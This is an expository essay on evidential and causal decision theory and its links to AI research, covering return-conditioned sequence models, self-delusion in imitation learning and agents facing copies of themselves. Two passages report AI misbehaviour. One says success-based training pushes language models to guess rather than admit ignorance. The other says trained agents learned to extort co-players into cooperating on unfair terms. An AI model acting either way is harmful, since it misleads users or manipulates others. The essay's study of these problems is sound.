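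While the student makes up her mind, her probabilities of passing given each act stay at 0.8 and 0.3. Jeffrey proposes that regarding studying as a cause of passing means having these probabilities stay constant during deliberation. Her probability that she studied, given that she passed, does change, so on his proposal she doesn't regard passing as a cause of studying. This lets him distinguish cause from effect, which he couldn't do from her probabilities at any one moment.

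A Newcomb problem specifies too many probabilities for you to be able to deliberate. Suppose that the closed box is empty for 99% of people who take both boxes and 1% of people who take only one, and that 99% of the empty boxes are in front of people who take both. Together, these figures imply that your probability of taking both boxes is one half. If they all have to remain true while you deliberate, that probability can't change, so you can never make up your mind.

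Jeffrey gives a more realistic case based on the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might both incline people to smoke and cause cancer. Suppose a smoker is 30% sure that she has the bad version of the gene. With the bad version, she has a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer. With the good version, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. Smoking itself does no harm. Her probability of cancer is about 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits. We can match the differences in value that Jeffrey reports by setting the utility of continuing at 100 without cancer and 1 with it, and the utility of quitting at 95 without cancer and 0 with it.

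| | not knowing which version she has | knowing she has the bad version | knowing she has the good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue | 90.8 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| quit | 92.6 | 76.0 | 94.1 |

Quitting is better news by 1.8 before the smoker knows which version of the gene she has, but continuing is better news once she knows, whichever it is. In the same way, studying was better news before the student learned her result and not studying was better news afterward, and we concluded that she should study. For the smoker, though, Jeffrey thinks the columns on the right are the better guide, because the chances of cancer given each version of the gene stay constant as she learns about herself, whereas the chances given that she smokes or quits do not.

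Jeffrey thinks her genes have already committed her to a 90% or a 50% chance of continuing. In his view, she therefore has no choice to make and is only trying to find out how her mind is made up, so he doesn't conclude that she should choose to continue. Continuing would still be the better outcome for her, but he compares it to winning a gamble in which she is the wheel.

He models the original Newcomb problem with an urn that contains an unknown proportion of tickets marked "one box" and "two boxes". Your choice and the prediction are separate draws from this urn. At first, when you think every proportion equally likely, taking one box is worth about $667,000 and taking two about $334,000. As you become surer what is in the urn, your draw is weaker evidence about the predictor's, and the advantage of taking one box shrinks. If you become about 99.9% sure of either choice, taking two boxes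 becomes better news by a few dollars.

On this view, the 1965 rule was correct for all genuine decisions, because the probabilities given each act don't change during deliberation in such decisions. Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs in a circle, where each step looks possible but the whole is not.

Joyce objects that this underestimates what a person can know about her own acts. Deciding to take one box gives her excellent evidence that she will take it, and this can outweigh whatever she believed about how people like her behave. She is free to believe what she likes about her own immediate acts, so she can see them as free choices. If Joyce is right, Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and genuine counterexamples to the evidential rule. His objection is stronger for the boxes than for the smoker. Many smokers have decided to quit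 and failed, but almost anyone can decide to pick up one box and then do it. Jeffrey himself says that the original problem seems bizarre because the acts are so simple. And someone standing in front of the boxes has to do something, even if Jeffrey denies that it counts as a decision.

### Treating the decision theory itself as a cause

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, blames part of the deadlock on philosophers who say that one theory does better than another without saying how they measure success. He defines both theories in a structural model, where each variable has an equation listing its direct causes and a random term for everything else. We represent an intervention by deleting a variable's equation and setting its value from outside.

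Sjölander adds two variables that most accounts leave implicit. M is the agent's model of the situation, which may be mistaken, and D is the decision theory she follows. If D is evidential, she uses M to calculate the expected utility conditional on each act and chooses the act with the highest. If D is causal, she chooses the act that, according to M, would have the highest expected utility if an intervention set it.

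Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, perhaps through education, if everyone would follow it. He measures a theory by the average utility people would have if an intervention made them all follow it. He proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory if people's models are correct in the respects their theory needs and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts.

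A third theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory, does at least as well as either of the other two. Each agent maximizes her own utility under an intervention, while his versions of the other two theories use population averages. Suppose that studying is best for 60% of students and not studying is best for the other 40%, with the same gain for everyone who makes the right choice. If they all follow causal decision theory, they all study, which is the wrong choice for 40% of them. If they follow the personal theory with correct models, they all choose correctly. But a correct model here means that each student knows exactly what would happen to her under each option, so it isn't surprising that these students do best. With that knowledge, the student in our example would have no uncertainty left for a decision theory to deal with.

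Newcomb's problem can break the condition that a theory affects utility only through acts, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability that he expects two boxes would rise if we changed someone from evidential to causal decision theory. Evidential decision makers take one box and causal ones take two, so the causal theory does better by

1,000 − 1,000,000 × Δ

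and it comes out ahead only if Δ is below 0.001. This is the same threshold as Jeffrey's, but Jeffrey's is about how strongly your act is correlated with the prediction, and Δ measures how far your decision theory influences it.

Suppose the predictor relies on age and education, which affect the theory people come to hold. He may be very accurate, but teaching someone a different theory wouldn't change his prediction. Δ is then zero, and causal decision theory does better by $1,000. If he instead reads signs that the theory itself produces, such as eye movements or brain activity, Δ could be as high as 0.98, and evidential decision theory would then do better by $979,000. Either kind of predictor could be right 99% of the time.

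Sjölander's measure addresses the policy-maker's question, which differs from the one facing someone whose closed box is already full or empty. It is also a causal measure, since it is defined by what would happen if we intervened on people's decision theories. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept all of these results and still take both boxes. If she were choosing a school for her children and expected them to meet a predictor who reads brain activity, she would have good reason to pick one that taught evidential decision theory.

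## Choosing actions by conditioning a sequence model on success

Evidential and causal decision theory both start from an act and calculate how well things can be expected to go if the agent performs it. Some AI systems instead start from a good result, which the user specifies, and predict which act would have come before it.

These systems belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems to act using numerical rewards. They learn from records of past episodes, called trajectories, which list each situation, the action taken in it and the reward that followed. A trajectory's total reward is its return. A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, so it can learn from trajectories to predict the next action. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version, behavioral cloning,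 in which the model copies an expert's actions. But a model that copies mediocre players will play about as badly as they did.

### Decision Transformer

Return-conditioned models are meant to learn good behavior from mixed records. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced the best-known one, which uses the same kind of neural network as most language models. It works like this:

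1. During training, the model's input at each step includes the situation and the total reward that the player went on to collect from that point. The model learns to predict the player's action from these.
2. To use the model, someone enters a high target, such as an expert's score, as if a player had already gone on to collect it.
3. The model generates an action to match.
4. The program carries out the action, subtracts the reward it receives from the target, and repeats the process in the new situation.

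The model never calculates how good an action is. In one demonstration, it still generated shortest paths to the goal after learning from random walks on a small network of points.

Chen and colleagues also tested the model on four Atari games, using 1% of the recorded experience of another AI system. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, it scored 267.5 at Breakout, against 211.1 for conservative Q-learning, a strong method that, unlike the model, estimates the value of each action. At Qbert it scored only 15.4, against 104.2. On simulated robots it averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for plain copying. Copying only the trajectories with the highest returns often did about as well, which suggests that the model succeeded largely by imitating those trajectories.

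### Jeffrey's formula in reverse

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a player chose act A, given the return R, is

P(A given R) = P(R given A) × P(A) / P(R)

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that a return-conditioned model with unlimited data would choose its acts with exactly these probabilities. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same rule for continuous returns, with probability densities in place of probabilities.

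Jeffrey's formula averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. Conditioning on success uses Bayes' rule instead, which multiplies the chance of reaching the target given the act by P(A), the act's frequency in the data. The result doesn't reflect how bad the other outcomes are, and it depends on P(A), which has no bearing on whether the act is a good idea.

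Suppose we train a model on the records of many students, in which the four kinds of world occur as often as our student expects. If we condition on passing, the model chooses studying with probability 0.73, which is the probability we calculated that a student who passed had studied. If we condition on a utility of 10, the highest in the table, the model never chooses studying, because only students who pass without studying get 10. Yet studying has the higher desirability, 6 compared with 3 for not studying.

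### The safe act and the gamble

A simpler case shows how badly this can go. A safe act always pays 5. A gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, so its desirability is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. Both acts are equally common in the data. If we condition on a reward of 10,

P(gamble given 10) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model always gambles, and loses nine times out of ten.

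| Condition | Probability of the safe act | Probability of the gamble | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (copy the data) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| the reward is 10 | 0 | 1 | −8 |
| the reward is 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| the reward is at least 5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 3.8 |

The model's prediction is correct, since everyone who won 10 had gambled. "I win 10" would be the best possible news, but the agent can't choose it, and the act that usually comes before it may not be the best news among the available acts. More data wouldn't help, because the probabilities in the calculation are already exact.

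### Planning as inference

An older approach, planning as inference, also treats choice as a question about what probably happened. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews it. We add a yes-or-no variable for whether each step was "optimal", and set the probability of "yes" to e raised to the power of the reward. (Rewards must be zero or less for this to be a probability, but we can subtract a constant to ensure that.) We then suppose that every step was optimal and infer the acts. Given this supposition, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its ordinary probability times e to the power of its total reward.

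If outcomes don't depend on chance, the trajectory with the highest total reward is the most probable. Levine warns that when they do, the method favors risky acts, because one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. In our example, subtracting 10 from each reward gives −5 for the safe act and 0 or −20 for the gamble. The safe act is then "optimal" with probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and the gamble with probability about 0.1. If the two acts start out equally probable, the method chooses the gamble 94% of the time.

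The method's choices also depend on the unit in which rewards are measured, which is only a convention in Jeffrey's theory. If we divide all the rewards by 10, the two probabilities become 0.61 and 0.22, and the method chooses the safe act 73% of the time.

The method goes wrong because conditioning on success changes the model's beliefs about luck as well as about the act. Given that the gamble was "optimal", it almost certainly won. Levine's remedy is variational inference, an approximation that leaves the chances unchanged and adjusts only the probabilities of the acts. The gamble then has a value of −8, and on the original scale the safe act gets nearly all the probability.

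### When the two methods agree

Conditioning on a high return finds the best act if each act always has the same result. If the gamble paid −8 every time, 5 would be the highest reward in the data, and conditioning on it would pick the safe act, however rare that act was.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a more general result, for tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose each step departs from its usual result with probability of at most ε, and the target return occurs in the data with probability of at least α. Suppose also that the program lowers the target by each reward it receives. The average return then falls short of the target by at most

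ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With ε = 0 the model hits its target. But a small ε isn't enough if the target is also rare. The gamble has an ε of 0.1, because it departs from its usual result of −10 one time in ten, and a reward of 10 has an α of 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem's bound on the shortfall is then 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

Rare targets are a problem even when outcomes don't depend on luck. In another of the paper's examples, the better first move leads to a place where the right follow-up gives a reward of 1, but players chose that follow-up only one time in ten. The worse first move leads to a place where the right follow-up gives 0.5, and players chose it half the time. Most players with a fairly good total therefore made the worse first move. To learn the better one, the model needs trajectories with more than half of the highest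 possible total, which the worse move can never reach. The number of trajectories this takes grows exponentially with the length of the task, and for 20 steps it is about ten billion. A method that estimates the value of each step separately doesn't need a complete trajectory of good play.

### The pull of habit

Because of the factor P(A), conditioning on success favors acts that people often choose. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which players choose a good act with probability ε and a bad act otherwise. The good act succeeds with probability 1 − ε and the bad act with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the two acts account for the same number of successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so conditioning on success picks each half the time, although the good act is nine times as likely to succeed.

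Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies this procedure when outcomes are classed only as success or failure. He proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, though it may barely raise it. If two acts are equally common in the data and succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, the conditioned model chooses the better one with probability 0.505. This closes only 1% of the gap in success rate between copying the data and always choosing the better act.

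In Russo's formula for a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of the acts' success rates divided by the square of their average. If the student's success is passing, the rates are 0.8 and 0.3 and their average is 0.55, so the gain is 0.25² / 0.55², or about 21%. Her chance of passing rises from 0.55 to 0.66. Conditioning again on records of the new behavior would raise it further, since each round multiplies the odds of studying by 0.8 / 0.3. After three rounds she would study 95% of the time. Russo cautions that repeated conditioning could stall if the model stops trying some acts.

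His guarantee applies only to success as we define it. If we define success as winning 10, conditioning raises the rate of success in the gambling example from 0.05 to 0.1, but lowers the average reward from −1.5 to −8.

### Experiments in random environments

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out that these models had mostly been tested on tasks with little or no randomness, such as Atari games and simulated robots. They built three tasks with more randomness.

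The first was a gamble with three acts. One always pays 1, and another pays 1 about half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The data came from 100,000 random choices, so conditioning on a reward of 1 picks the second of these a third of the time, for an expected reward of −0.17. The second task was Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, where a win pays 1 and a loss −1. The third was a version of the puzzle game 2048 that pays 1 for making a tile of 128 and nothing otherwise, with data from a mix of random and expert play.

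The table gives the best average score of each method over three training runs. The highest possible score is 1 in every task.

| | Return-conditioned model | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER, the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamble | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, the return-conditioned model never averaged more than 0.2. In 2048, training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve the return-conditioned model. It imitates random players who got lucky along with experts who played well. Risk-seeking can't be the problem in this game, since the only rewards are 0 and 1.

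ESPER sorts trajectories into groups and conditions on the average return of a group. One network assigns the groups, and a second is trained to predict from them what the environment will do next. Training penalizes the first network when its groups improve the second's predictions, so that the groups reflect how people played rather than luck. In our example, one group would contain the safe acts, with an average of 5, and the other the gambles, with an average of −8. Conditioning on the higher average picks the safe act. In effect, ESPER replaces the return with an estimate of desirability. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER needs a fairly good model of the environment and that its training can be unstable.

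Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran experiments, but their tasks were deterministic and mainly tested what happens when high returns are rare in the data. In one, a point had to reach a goal in the middle of a plane, and the data came from a random walk that drifted towards a corner. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, hardly any recorded walk had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return. The models did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

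### Repairs and present use

Russo's remedy for the gamble is to rescale rewards to run from 0 to 1 and label each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled reward. The safe act then succeeds with probability 0.75 and the gamble with probability 0.1, so conditioning on success picks the safe act 88% of the time. An act's chance of success now rises with its desirability, so conditioning increases the probability of the act that Jeffrey's formula ranks highest by the largest factor. Habitual acts still have an advantage, but only because they start with higher probabilities.

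Conditioning on success is connected to Bolker's uniqueness theorem. Suppose each of the student's outcomes counts as a success with probability (u + 5.5) / 20, where u is its utility. Given success, the probability that she studied is 0.575, and the probability that she studied and passed is 0.54. These match the figures for c = 0.1 in the table of alternative probabilities that fit her preferences. They match because this kind of conditioning multiplies the probability of each proposition by 1 + c × des, as Bolker's transformation does. Someone whose ordinary probabilities were the student's probabilities given success could therefore rank every proposition just as she does.

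In practice, people often count a trajectory as a success if its return passes some threshold. Russo compares this definition with his own in an example with 100 acts, where one act reliably pays about 0.9 and the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. A fairly high threshold works better than his definition because it separates the reliable act more sharply from the rest. A very high threshold favors the volatile acts and does worse than copying the data. The same happens with the safe act and the gamble. Conditioning on a return of at least 5 picks the safe act 91% of the time, slightly more than Russo's definition does, and any higher threshold always picks the gamble.

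Much of the other recent work concerns stitching, or combining the good parts of different trajectories. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the difficulty of stitching "the central limitation" of these models. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reset the target at every step to the highest remaining return that the data contain for the current situation. This lets the model switch from one player's good opening to another's good finish. But it doesn't address luck. The highest return in our example is 10, so a model that aimed for it would gamble.

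Another criticism is that the target often has too little influence on a model's behavior. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) reports that behavior can match the requested return poorly. It also reports that RADT, a 2025 design, improves the match by adding a layer to each block of the network, which substantially increases computation.

Russo notes that conditioning on success is now a standard part of training language models. Developers generate many answers, keep those that are correct or that people rate highly, and train the model to imitate them. Writing has no random transitions, because each word is added to the text before it, so a model that fits the successful answers well should succeed about as often as the theory predicts. If only correctness matters, his guarantee applies directly. But if a wrong answer does more harm than an admission of ignorance, keeping only the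 correct answers favors gambling on a guess, because "I don't know" never counts as correct.

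## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A sequence model can go wrong even if it only copies an expert's actions and nobody asks it for a high return. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that such a model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world, an error they call self-delusion.

### The prize and the frog

In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize, worth +1, and the other holds a frog, worth −1. The two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from a long record of which box she opened and what she found, but the record leaves out what she knew.

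Half the entries are "box 1, prize" and the other half are "box 2, prize". The model learns to predict the expert perfectly. Before she acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she opens box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

Now let the model open a box itself, without the expert's knowledge:

1. It predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1.

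2. It adds this action to the history as if the expert had taken it, and updates its belief about where the prize is:
P(prize in 1 given open 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1
Here 1 and 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2.

3. It therefore predicts with certainty that it will find the prize.

If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. The true chance is one half for either box. With the model's probabilities, Jeffrey's formula gives each box a desirability of +1, but the correct value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

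Both boxes get the same inflated value, so the error doesn't affect which box the model prefers, but it matters when the model has another option. If the model could walk away with 0.5, it would open a box instead and be worse off by 0.5 on average.

### Treating actions as interventions

According to Ortega and colleagues, the model goes wrong because the location of the prize is a hidden common cause of which box the expert opens and what she finds. The location doesn't influence the model's own choice, so that choice is not evidence about where the prize is.

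Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which we write as do(a). This cuts the action's links to its usual causes. The belief about the prize then stays as it was, so

P(prize in 1 given do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = 1/2

and opening either box is worth 0. Once the model looks inside the box, it updates on what it sees in the usual way. More generally, let θ be a hypothesis about the hidden facts, a the model's action and o what it then observes. The two methods multiply the prior probability of θ by different factors, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

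conditioning: P(θ) × P(a given θ) × P(o given θ and a)

intervening: P(θ) × P(o given θ and a)

The intervention drops the middle factor, which is the evidence the action would provide if the expert had taken it. If the model already knows where the prize is, the two methods agree because the action provides no further evidence.

Most work in reinforcement learning avoids the error without mentioning interventions, because it gives actions no probabilities. Each action instead selects a distribution over results, much like in the model by Fishburn that Spohn prefers to Jeffrey's. Ortega and colleagues also suggest a parallel in the brain. It keeps a copy of its motor commands so that it doesn't mistake their effects for outside events, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

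To use the remedy, we need to know what causes what. Suppose a host waits until someone chooses a box and then puts the prize in it. Choosing box 1 would then make it certain that the prize is there, even if we treat the choice as an intervention. The model can't learn this from the record, which would look the same whether the host followed the player's choice or both boxes always held a prize.

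### How the error grows

Ortega and colleagues also simulate a longer task with five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates her for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best.

From these figures we can calculate how one pull changes the model's odds that the arm it pulled is the best one:

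| | the arm pays | the arm doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| conditioning on the pull | × 18 | × 2 |
| intervening | × 3 | × 1/3 |

If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull alone multiplies the odds that the arm is best by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. This outweighs the evidence from a failure, so the model becomes more confident in the arm even after a failed pull. If it pulls a bad arm four times and wins once, these odds rise by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 144, when they should fall by a factor of 9.

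In three sample runs with conditioning, the model settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. In three runs with interventions, it tried more arms at first and was pulling the best one nearly every time by the end. These six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains their results. The corrected model is equivalent to an older method called Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as an expert would if that hypothesis were true.

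Ortega and colleagues apply the same diagnosis to conditioning on success, since picking a high target gives a model no evidence about the hidden facts. They also apply it to language models, for which the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that wrongly tells a customer the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked a second time. They expect the effect of a model treating its own words as evidence to be small when the user's words make the situation clear, and large when the user's words are ambiguous.

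### Is conditioning to blame?

An evidential decision theorist can accept the whole calculation and deny that it counts against her theory, because Jeffrey's formula uses the agent's own probabilities. The figure of 1 is the probability that the prize is in box 1 given that *the expert* opens that box. An agent without the expert's knowledge needs the probability that the prize is there given that *she* opens the box. If she knows that she is guessing, this probability is one half. She gives each combination of location and choice a probability of 1/4, so conditioning gives each box a desirability of 0 without interventions.

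It isn't enough for the agent to consult her own model, as Sjölander's evidential agent does, because she models the average utility of the people who in fact perform each act. An agent with a perfect model of the experts would still expect +1 from either box. So Sjölander's definition gives good advice only if everyone in the population chooses with the same information as the agent.

The training method that Ortega and colleagues recommend seems to me the best evidence for the evidential reply. They call it counterfactual teaching:

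1. The model predicts what the expert would do, and then acts on a random draw from its prediction.
2. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what she would have done at that point.
3. Training penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the expert's action, whatever the model itself did.
4. The episode continues from the model's action, and the model also learns to predict the actual results.

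They prove that if a flexible enough model is trained to convergence in this way, its ordinary conditional probabilities, given its own past actions, equal the probabilities under intervention. In the prize example, the model would open boxes at random, find a frog half the time, and learn that its choice predicts nothing. It would still condition on its actions, but with probabilities learned from its own record.

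The causal decision theorist can answer that this doesn't explain how the agent knows, before she has such a record, that her choice is independent of the prize. She knows because nobody told her where the prize is, which is a judgment about what influences her choice. An evidential decision theorist doesn't have to call this judgment causal, since she needs only the belief that the choice and the prize are independent. But the causal calculation is useful in practice because, once the agent knows how the expert chose, it lets her keep what she can learn from the expert's record and discard only the part that doesn't apply to her.

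The example therefore shows that conditional probabilities taken from someone else's behavior can be the wrong ones for you, and it is not a counterexample to the evidential rule. In Newcomb's problem, though, your choice is still evidence about the box after you account for everything you know about yourself, and the two theories do disagree.

A small change to the story shows that treating an act as an intervention can also discard useful evidence. Suppose an agent faintly hears the frog without realizing it, and so leans towards the box with the prize 60% of the time. If she follows her leaning, opening a box is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Simple intervention still gives it a value of 0, so she would wrongly take a guaranteed 0.1 instead.

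The agent can fix this by treating her leaning as an observation and only her act as an intervention. The box she leans towards is then worth 0.2 and the other −0.2. An evidential agent who notices her leaning gets the same values by conditioning on it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a method that likewise separates the action an agent intended from the one it takes, and infers a hidden factor from the intended action.

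### Learning from demonstrations alone

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is available to answer questions. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem. If the model picks a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording doesn't help, because the hidden facts may have been different. Adding more recordings doesn't help either, because the expert's knowledge shaped all of them.

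*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) proposes a compromise. The model first learns from demonstrations, which can teach it things that take a lot of data to learn, such as the rules of a game or the grammar of a language. A shorter period of training on the correct distribution then removes the delusion. This takes fewer resources than training the model on that distribution from the start, but it still requires more than the demonstrations.

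Some effects can be computed from recordings, however. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) uses the sequential backdoor criterion, which guarantees that an effect can be computed this way for a single agent when the observed variables account for the misleading correlations. The standard criterion is not met when other agents act at the same time. It is also not met in the example of the boxes, because the record leaves out the one fact that determined the expert's choice.

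Recent experiments with trained models mostly concern a related problem, in which the model learns the wrong cause of the expert's actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard. The brake light is on whenever the driver brakes, so the system may learn to brake in response to the light instead of the road hazard that made the driver brake. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes an expert who turns right in an eastward gust and an imitator that learns to turn right whenever a wind indicator points east.

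*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a problem of this kind on 12 Atari games with part of the screen masked. Standard methods struggled to learn from the demonstrations, while a version designed to allow for hidden causes learned useful behavior in most games. That version failed when the demonstrator's play left no usable data in the visible part of the screen. These results support the causal explanation of why copying fails, but they are only indirect evidence about self-delusion, because a model can misinterpret an expert's actions without drawing conclusions from its own.

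### Agents that condition on purpose

Other researchers have built a theory around the step that Ortega and colleagues want to remove. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that predicts both what it will observe and what it will do. Its hypotheses are about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent as well as its environment. After each action it updates the weight of each universe:

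new weight = old weight × (probability of the action in that universe) / (overall probability of the action)

It then updates again on what it observes. The first update uses the factor that an intervention drops.

An embedded best response is a policy that maximizes expected future reward when the agent predicts the results of each action by conditioning on it. For a single choice, this is Jeffrey's rule. Like that rule, it requires every action to have a positive probability, and it requires this after every possible history.

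Such an agent need not be misled in the box example. Suppose it is 90% confident that it chooses with the expert's knowledge and 10% confident that it is guessing, and that someone hides the prize anew each round. It expects to find the prize with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Once it finds a frog, it rules out that it has the expert's knowledge, and from then on it expects to find the prize half the time.

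Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if its initial beliefs give some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent as it really is. The model in the original example doesn't meet this condition, because in both of its hypotheses whoever opens the box knows where the prize is.

Pessimistic errors are harder to correct. For example, the student never studies because she thinks she would study only in a panic. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy in any environment, some beliefs would trap an agent in this way. They think conditioning on one's own actions could make such traps worse, because the action itself counts as bad news.

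They give two reasons for conditioning instead of intervening. Conditioning allows new forms of cooperation, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. The second is a good reason to describe such models with the theory, but not to think that they choose well, since the deluded model also estimates conditional probabilities.

Later they add that an agent is part of the universe and doesn't act on it from outside, so treating its choice as an intervention would be artificial. A causal decision theorist can reply that intervening, like imaging, is a way of supposing that she does something. She can use it while believing that her choice has causes like everything else.

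### Meeting a copy of oneself

The case for conditioning is stronger when an agent plays against a copy of itself, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a clone that troubled Jeffrey. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If an agent is certain that the other player will make the same choice, its conditional expected utility is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. By the causal calculation, defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does.

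They also consider two copies that don't know they are copies. The copies play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Let q be an agent's confidence that the other is a copy, and c the probability that a player who isn't a copy would cooperate. Then

des(cooperate) = 2 × [q + (1 − q) × c]

des(defect) = 1 + 2 × (1 − q) × c

The difference is 2q − 1, so the agent cooperates once it is more than half sure that it faces a copy. Two copies that break ties in the same way always make the same move. This gradually raises q, because a different player would probably make a different move sooner or later.

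Suppose each agent starts 10% confident that the other is a copy, 5% of other players always defect against a defector, and each of the rest has a 50% chance of giving up defection in any round. After three rounds of mutual defection q is about 0.40, and after four it is just over 0.50, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If they had started less than about 4.8% confident, they would have defected forever. Meulemans and colleagues think the initial confidence should be fairly high, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as much information to describe as one with two different agents.

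Causal decision makers could learn just as well from the same history that they were facing copies, and they would still defect. So better prediction doesn't settle the dispute over whether to use the prediction as a reason for acting. Once the agents are certain to cooperate, they also never test their belief that defecting would mean the other defects too. Meulemans and colleagues have to define the value of defecting as a limit, by giving defection a small probability and letting that probability shrink to zero. If the agents instead believe that the other's move is independent of their own, the theory yields the usual equilibrium, in which both defect.

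In later experiments by some of the same researchers, agents learned to cooperate for a different reason. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models to predict their own moves as well as their opponents', and to favor moves that led to higher rewards in simulated play. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in games of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies, without being told which opponent they had.

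Weis and colleagues traced this cooperation to extortion. To do well against many different opponents, an agent has to adapt during a game, and another agent can exploit this by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or knew from the start whom they were playing. A standard method that learns without predicting its own moves also produced cooperation in the mixed setting, so cooperation didn't require the agents to treat their own choices as evidence about each other.
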